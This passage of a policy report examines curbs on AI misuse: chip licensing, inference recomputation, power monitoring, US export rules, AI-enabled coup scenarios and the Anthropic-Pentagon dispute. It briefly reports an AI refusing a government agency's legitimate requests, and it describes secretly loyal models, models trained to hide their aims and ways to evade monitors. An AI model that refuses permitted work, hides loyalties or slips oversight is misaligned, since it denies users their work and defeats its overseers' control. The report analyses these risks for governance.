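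The scheme is hard to enforce against a country that refuses to comply. If the country never joins the convention, its courts have no convention to apply, and its developers can sell Marlow a model without the limits. Other countries could ban the model from their markets, which would hurt a developer that wanted customers there. But a ban wouldn't remove weights people had already downloaded.

A country that joins and then ignores the rules is only slightly easier to deal with. The agency could investigate and publish a finding against it, but Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that enforcement ultimately depends on national authorities, which in this case refuse to act. As a precedent, they point to the mostly successful effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Model weights are harder to track than uranium, however, because a government can copy them onto a few disks, while nuclear inspectors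 can count uranium and visit the plants that enrich it. The large collections of chips used in training are more like enrichment plants.

A hostile member could also use the convention against everyone else. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that cautious AI systems could avoid anything that any adjudicator in the system might call a violation. If one government's courts ruled that criticism of its leaders violated their rights, AI systems in other countries might refuse to write it. The convention would need a way to exclude such rulings, and its members would have to agree on when to use it.

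## Checks on chips and in data centres

Marlow can copy a model's weights onto a disk and retrain them cheaply, but it needs physical chips to run them. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a small number of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A government that can't control Marlow's copy of a model might therefore still be able to control the hardware it runs on.

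These checks work better for training a model than for running one. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips to train, while a few chips can run it. If training takes 10,000 chips and running takes ten, the chips from one training run could supply 1,000 sites, each with its own copy, and Marlow needs only one of them.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

Marlow would probably rent its chips from a cloud provider, which knows who is paying and how much computing they use. A law could require providers to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones, as banks already do.

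American rules now require something similar for a narrower purpose. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that they appeared free to rent them in countries such as Malaysia. A Commerce Department rule against this took effect on 19 November 2026.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says exporters should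 keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts serving these companies.

Running at their theoretical peak, 750 H100s would take about five months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is aimed at large-scale computing. It also depends on where the customer comes from, not on what the customer runs. A pump maker with no parent company in those countries could rent ten chips for a break-in without triggering it. If checks covered much smaller customers, there would be a record that Marlow had rented the chips, but investigators would still have to find out how it used them.

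The same rule formally removed a January 2025 control on the export of certain model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The government had never enforced that control.

### Chips that run only approved models

A chip could also check a model before running it. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The developer submits a finished model, and an approving body tests it.
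2. The body calculates a fingerprint of the weights and signs it with a private key, a secret number that lets only its holder produce valid signatures. The signed licence can include an expiry date.
3. The chip maker stores the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, in memory that the chip's owner can't alter.
4. When an operator loads a model, the chip calculates the fingerprint again, compares it with the licence and checks the signature and date.
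5. If any check fails, the chip stops or slows down.

These steps combine two kinds of research. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes signed licences that limit how a customer can use a chip, while *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) covers checks on the model itself. Fingerprinting a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, so the second paper proposes fingerprinting it on the AI chip instead.

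If Marlow fine-tunes an approved model to accept intrusion jobs, the model's fingerprint changes and the chip won't run it. This check would protect refusals that developers can't make tamper-resistant in the weights. However, the fingerprint also changes when a hospital fine-tunes the model on medical notes. If each of the 900,000 models once hosted on Hugging Face needed an hour's review, reviewing them all would take about 500 people a year.

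The signature covers only the weights, so Marlow could still jailbreak the approved model or run it without filters unless the licence also covered the surrounding software. The chip also has to detect that it is running an AI model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one design in which the operator declares what kind of work it is loading and where in memory the weights are. Marlow could claim that its model was a simulation of water flowing through a pump. A chip that rejected all unsigned software would prevent this but would also block much ordinary engineering work.

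Whoever holds the private key decides which models people can run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that licences could require signatures from one authority, or from all or a majority of a group of governments. *Resourced Authority* (2026) lists a regulator, an escrow agent or a set number of representatives as possible key holders. It also notes that hardware can't judge whether a model has caused harm, so people would still have to decide that.

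Licences that expire give the key holder an off switch. A chip's owner could block a stop signal, but can't forge a new licence. If licences lasted 30 days, a regulator that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model could stop every copy on these chips within a month, without knowing where the copies were. It could also stop a model that criticised the government. People can currently avoid a censored chatbot by running an open-weight model themselves, but these chips could prevent this. Requiring five of nine governments to sign each licence would prevent any one of them from approving or blocking a model alone, although five could still do so together.

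Intel already sells licences that unlock certain functions on its chips, so the basic method works commercially. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says that research on licensing AI hardware is at an early stage and that more work is needed on how owners might get around the limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says that chip makers would probably need a legal mandate to include a licensing system.

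### Recomputing a sample of answers

An inspector could instead let a data centre run any model and check afterwards that it was the one declared. Customers already have reason to want this check, because a provider can save money by quietly substituting a smaller or compressed model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that didn't match the original weights.

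The data centre would keep a log of requests and answers. An inspector would pick some requests at random and recompute the answers with a trusted copy of the declared model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose running this recomputation on a separate, isolated server, so that someone who has taken over the main system can't interfere with the check.

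The difficulty is that a model normally chooses each word partly at random. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, get around this by having the data centre and the inspector use the same seed, a number that determines the random choices. For each possible next token, the software calculates

score = model's preference + temperature × random noise

and picks the token with the highest score. The temperature is a setting that controls how much the noise matters. With the same model and seed, the inspector's copy should nearly always pick the same token. Tiny rounding differences between machines cause occasional mismatches, but over 98% of tokens still agree.

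The inspector then measures the size of each mismatch. Suppose the trusted copy gives "valve" a score of 8.2 and "pump" 8.1, and the logged answer contains "pump". The gap of 0.1 could easily be a rounding error. If the logged answer instead contains "password", which scores 2.0, the gap is 6.2, and rounding is unlikely to explain it. The inspector averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest machines.

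Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on models with 8 billion to 30 billion weights. With 300 tokens, it scored above 0.999 at distinguishing the original model from a heavily compressed version, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the inspector had to allow for several types of chip, the method had trouble detecting the smallest changes in one of the three models.

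The method requires no extra computing from the provider. Checking a finished answer is often three to five times faster than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. An inspector who recomputed 1% of the answers would therefore need only about 0.2% to 0.3% as much computing as the data centre used. Cryptographic proofs would require less trust, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model, after about 23 days of preparation.

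These tests covered compression, wrong settings and simulated software faults, but not the removal of refusals. The method would probably catch Marlow's altered model on a request that the original would decline, because the two models' answers would differ from the first few words on. On ordinary requests, the answers might be nearly identical. If one answer in 10,000 involved a request that the original would decline, an inspector who checked 1,000 at random would have about a 10% chance of seeing one, and would need to check about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Filtering the log for suspicious requests first and recomputing only those answers would take less computation.

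### Finding work that nobody declared

Recomputing answers won't reveal the break-in if the data centre leaves it out of its log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record fingerprints of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. An attack on Tessel's network would have to pass through the device, whereas a model designing a toxin might produce only a page of text. The design is schematic, so the device still has to be built and tested.

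Electricity use can also indicate what a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into an AI chip and looked for patterns that didn't fit the declared work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 1,100 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well.

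The monitor first needs a recording of honest work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can later miss the same activity without any sign of a problem. Kimpson's main test also concerned hidden training. An altered copy of an approved model does the same kind of arithmetic with slightly different numbers, so its current would probably look much like the original's.

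*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) adds that an inspector can't confirm from a power meter alone that the declared work took place. The inspector would need to combine the meter's readings with a check such as recomputation.

### American chip legislation in December 2026

Congress is close to passing three bills on chips, all aimed mainly at China. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders agreed to include them in the annual defence bill, and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. The defence bill hadn't yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

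| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | In force | Licences for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese and certain other companies |
| Chip Security Act | Cleared for the defence bill | Location or inventory checks on advanced chips sent abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Cleared for the defence bill | Blocks sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months |
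| Match Act | Cleared for the defence bill | Tighter limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China |
| Remote Access Security Act | Proposed | Gives the Commerce Department authority over rented computing |

None of these measures requires a chip to check which model it runs. The Chip Security Act comes closest to building a control into hardware. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be hardware or software that checks a chip's location, but periodic inspections would also be enough. Rehman objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an inspection they knew was coming. This is a good objection, but the department could meet it by making inspections unannounced.

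Location checks can measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

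Nvidia's actions since then give his claim some support. On 30 November, it announced that foreign companies specialising in renting out AI chips would have to install its location-checking software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply.

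### What chip checks would miss

Chips already sold are the most obvious gap. Gomes expects them to keep working for years with limited guarantees or none, because a full system of built-in checks would mostly require new chips. If a law took effect in 2029 and chips lasted six years, Marlow could use unrestricted chips until about 2035.

Small models don't need data-centre chips. Harris's student ran an uncensored version of Llama 2 on a laptop, and few governments would want to approve everything people run on their laptops. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on declared chips also can't reach small secret data centres.

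Owners can also tamper with their chips. Gomes describes proposals to seal the security system inside a tamper-proof enclosure, but an owner has plenty of time to try to break into it in private. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that someone could also connect ordinary chips to compliant ones and use them to pass unlogged data. A stolen signing key would be worse, because the thief could approve any model. If the public key were in permanent memory, the chip maker might be unable to replace it, so a sensible design would include spare keys.

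Privacy is a problem mainly for recomputation, which requires a checking server to read the original requests. A hospital might reasonably refuse to let an inspector see its patients' records. The server could stay inside the data centre and report only how well the answers matched, but both sides would have to trust it. Power measurements reveal much less about what customers wrote, which is a good reason to develop them despite their weaknesses.

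### The closing window

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should stay able to stop the training of dangerous models, because controlling such models afterwards may be too difficult. His plan would ban training runs above a set size, gather large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. It would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. People could keep using existing models, as long as none was catastrophically dangerous.

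Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch even small groups of chips that could run it. Deleting the model wouldn't end the need for this monitoring, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Training produces many copies on different chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett concludes that it would be "far less costly" never to train such a model.

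Barnett says the time left to establish control is running out because chips are spreading and developers need less computing to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of how fast that need is falling range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 of the same chips in three years. Researchers are also learning to spread training across distant sites. Since nobody can tell in advance when control will become impossible, he wants governments to act early.

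His comparison is plausible, but he doesn't put figures on either side. Not training a model also means losing whatever good it would have done, and that loss could be very large. His definition of a dangerous model includes any model that someone could modify to cause a catastrophe, so a developer couldn't avoid the ban by training the model to refuse harmful requests.

The argument is strongest for harms where one missed copy could kill a great many people. More gaps are acceptable in a rule against commercial break-ins, and checks that covered most rented chips might still be worth having. Barnett says that his measures are less useful to governments that will accept much less certainty. But one of his proposals, to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large data centres, would also help with ordinary misuse. Marlow would then have to find a cloud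 provider that didn't check its identity.

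## When the operator is a government

Suppose the operator that wants Tessel's price sheet is the intelligence service of the country where Marlow makes its pumps. Marlow's managers would commit a crime if they ordered the break-in, but the service may have legal authority to spy on a foreign company. A model that refused to help the service could therefore be refusing a lawful order.

Governments are the hardest case for shared constraints. They write the rules, so they can exempt themselves. A large state can insist on holding a model's weights, or train its own model, and then the developer's safeguards don't matter. It can also threaten a developer's other business in ways that no private customer could. And armed forces prepare to do some of the things the constraints would forbid, such as disabling a power grid.

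### Military exemptions

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. According to the preamble, this is because national security remains each member state's responsibility. If a police force later uses a military system for ordinary police work, the Act applies to that use. It also covers systems sold for both civilian and military purposes, though not an army's use of them. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes therefore applies to a small app developer, but not to a spy agency that makes them with its own system to blackmail a diplomat.

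Bajgar and Horenovsky's rights convention likewise covers only civilian systems. This is understandable, because an army couldn't fight with systems that must never violate anyone's right to life, and few military powers would join a convention that required them to use such systems. But the convention leaves out the systems a ruler would most want for seizing power by force.

### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

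A leader who orders the arrest of a parliament needs soldiers to carry out the order, and they may refuse, delay or warn the victims. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. The paper, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, cyberattack and weapons design, and robots that can do a soldier's job. A leader with such systems might need no accomplices. The leader would not have to automate the whole army either, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop the rest from intervening.

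The paper describes three ways this could come about. The simplest is singular loyalty, in which AI systems openly obey one person or a small group. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. An army might buy robots in a hurry during a crisis and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. If the head of state then gave an illegal order, the robots might carry it out.

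A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. Once AI systems did most of the company's research, the head could tell them to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after. Eventually an army might buy a system that passed every security test and still had the loyalty. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until they can act on them, although in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to detect.

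Exclusive access means a few people have far more capable AI than everyone else. They could use it to design and build drones in secret, or to hack many military systems at once, particularly if those systems share the same software. Executives might get this access simply by asking for an unrestricted model and saying it would make them more productive.

Forethought proposes rules against each danger and technical checks to enforce them.

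| Danger | Main rules | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | AI systems follow the law, and no one person can command enough military AI for a coup | Outside groups test the refusals, and reviewers read logs of how people use the systems |
| Secret loyalty | AI systems refuse to help insert hidden loyalties, and armies use several developers | Auditors examine the model, its training data and the code, and security holds against the company's own executives |
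| Exclusive access | Developers share powerful models with several parts of government, and with the public where that is safe | Developers disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power |

The rule about command can be very effective if the people who approve an order are independent. Suppose an order needs approval from three officers, and each would approve an illegal one 20% of the time. All three would approve it 0.8% of the time. But if the president replaces them with officers who would each approve it 80% of the time, that rises to 51%.

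Using several developers helps for a similar reason. If a secretly loyal developer supplied a quarter of an army's autonomous forces, the other three-quarters could still resist. That only helps if they can act in time and nobody with authority over them orders them not to intervene.

### Objections to the coup argument

Much of the argument depends on machines that don't yet exist, especially robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought's estimate that AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of an expert system by 2030 also rests on the large assumption that each copy needs no more computation than a human brain. Long before anyone builds a robot army, a president could gain power more quietly by using obedient software to replace officials who might refuse orders or leak, and to watch opponents or prosecute them selectively.

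Human soldiers are also a weaker safeguard than the argument suggests. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all carried out by people. Machines that reliably refused illegal orders could make coups rarer. This is a good argument against keeping AI out of the armed forces entirely, but it depends on the refusals working, so it strengthens the case for constraints.

A rule to follow the law gives little guidance when the law is in dispute. If a president and a parliament each say the other is acting unconstitutionally, an AI system has to side with one of them or do nothing, and doing nothing may also help one side. A leader with a loyal majority can also change the law first to permit what the rule would have blocked. Forethought accepts that ambiguous cases are an unsolved problem, and adds that some steps towards a coup, such as inserting a secret loyalty,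 might not be illegal and would need a separate ban.

The most practical objection is that a government holding the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals at little cost. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but replies that many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and that safeguards take away such opportunities. A president who wants to remove the refusals from a thousand drones has to tell some engineers, and one of them might expose the plan. This reply is convincing as long as people do the engineering, but if AI systems do it, they would also have to refuse to remove the safeguards.

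Forethought also says that a government cannot unilaterally change the terms of service for AI it buys. Within a year, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had tested that claim.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the most detailed public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

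These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and couldn't alter a model or shut it down after delivery. A monitor in Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop every limit and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

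Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human involvement, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. American agencies have bought location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant, and say this is legal. Suppose an agency holds files on 300 million people and an analyst needs an hour to read each one. Reading them all would take 150,000 analysts a full year. If a model could read each file for ten cents, reading them all would cost $30 million. A practical limit on surveillance would disappear without any change in the law.

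The department held that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, a department official, said Anthropic had expected the department to phone for permission in real time if it needed an exception. That would be a serious problem in a battle. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the limits in its usage policy.

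On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal supply chain risk designations followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

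The dispute also shows how displacement works when the actual or alleged misuser is a state. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. According to a leaked memo that the government submitted to the court, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater". If he was right, the department replaced a supplier that imposed limits with one that imposed hardly any.

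### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it |
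| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Designation permanently blocked | Designation still in force in late November |

Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her remark that a worried Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". In August, she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, but found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

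The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the other statute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even if the developer means well. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but said the definition depends on what Anthropic does, not why. They also rejected the company's free-speech claim because, in their view, the department had excluded it for refusing a contract term.

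The courts appear to disagree about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits technically because they considered different points in time. Anthropic couldn't change a model it had already delivered, but it could train new refusals into the next one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, and that the appeals court relied on the company's training of the model and possible updates. The department tests each new model before approving it, which should catch the more obvious refusals.

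The department's worry about reliability has some basis. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A similar refusal in a missile defence system could lead to deaths. But the problem arose because the version of the model didn't suit the customer, and better testing seems a more proportionate response than treating the developer as a security threat.

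In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her warning that a contractor must now accept the defence secretary's demands or risk a designation. The wording supports the majority, since "any person" plainly includes an American company, but Henderson's account of what Congress was worried about is more believable.

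The majority's reading is awkward for shared constraints, because training a model to refuse certain acts is one of the main ways developers implement them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They think developers will be afraid to include any safeguard the department might dislike.

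On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but other federal agencies can still use Claude.

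### Limits that a legislature could set

A statute could bind the department itself, whichever model it buys, whereas a contract binds one supplier and the department can find another. Congress could, for example, require agencies to get its approval before deploying certain high-risk systems, such as armed robots inside the United States or software that selects people for arrest.

A law that required Congress to approve a deployment would constrain the president much more than one that only allowed Congress to object. American law on large arms sales only allows objection. The president notifies Congress, which can pass a resolution to block the sale, but the president can veto the resolution. In 2019, Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. Under a rule like this, opponents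 of a deployment would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. If the law required approval, a majority in either chamber could stop the deployment.

Congressional approval also has weaknesses. A president's party may control both chambers and approve everything. Congress might also approve a broad category once and never revisit it, as it did with the 2001 authorisation of military force, which later presidents used against groups that didn't exist in 2001. Having approvals expire after two years would help prevent this. Members would also need technical staff with security clearances, since much of what they judged would be secret.

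The government could also adopt a procurement rule to buy only AI agents that refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident in their case in this setting. Such a rule would be compatible with Hegseth's demand, because an agent that refuses only illegal acts still permits every lawful use. The disagreement would be over who decides what is lawful. Under the department's contract term, its own lawyers decide, but a law-following agent would sometimes refuse an order that an official insisted was legal.

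Hegseth created his contract rule with a memorandum, and a future secretary could create or abolish a law-following rule the same way. A condition that Congress attached to the department's funding would be harder to remove. It would also have to forbid the department from retraining the agent after delivery, and require it to let someone outside the department, such as an inspector reporting to Congress, test the copies in use.

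Members of Congress have also proposed banning particular uses. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in 2023, would deny federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacks meaningful human control. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant or similar order to get. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but it never became law. Neither bill would require technical constraints in the models themselves, but the data bill would address much of Anthropic's worry about surveillance, whichever company supplied the AI.

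The Defense Department wrote its own directive on autonomous weapons and can change it. The directive, as revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets.

### Censorship and the power to refuse

A compulsory constraint can also let the state decide what people may ask about, as China's content standard does. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality", and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. The government could use the same procurement power to require law-following systems. The order covers only the models the government buys, but a compulsory constraint would apply to everyone else's models too.

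The danger is greatest in the situation Forethought fears. A leader who controlled the list of forbidden requests could change it to allow help with a coup and forbid help with organising a protest.

The law could reduce this risk by listing acts, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, instead of subjects or opinions. It could also require a new statute for every addition and let anyone affected challenge an entry in court. Judge Lin's ruling would help too, if it stands, because it protects developers who publicly criticise what the government wants from them. But where a government ignores its courts, having no compulsory list might well be safer.

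It doesn't follow that companies should set the limits. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and Forethought counts the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt a coup. A developer that could decide during a war which operations its model would support would have a power no democracy should want it to have. Hegseth's complaint about a private veto is reasonable to that extent.

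But a seller's refusal to accept the buyer's terms is a veto only if the buyer has no other supplier. The department had others and soon signed one. If a single developer were years ahead of the rest, its refusal would be a far greater obstacle, and the government would be far more tempted to take the model by force of law. Even then, the government's claim to decide would be strongest for uses that Congress had authorised and courts could review, and weakest where the executive alone had decided what it was allowed to do to its own citizens.

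The two uses that Anthropic refused also differ in who is best placed to judge them. Whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon is partly a technical question, and a developer that thinks its product will kill the wrong people has good reason not to supply it for that purpose. How closely the government may watch Americans is a political question, on which neither Amodei nor Hegseth has special authority. Congress could answer it for every supplier at once, but until it does, the department can keep choosing the supplier whose terms it prefers.
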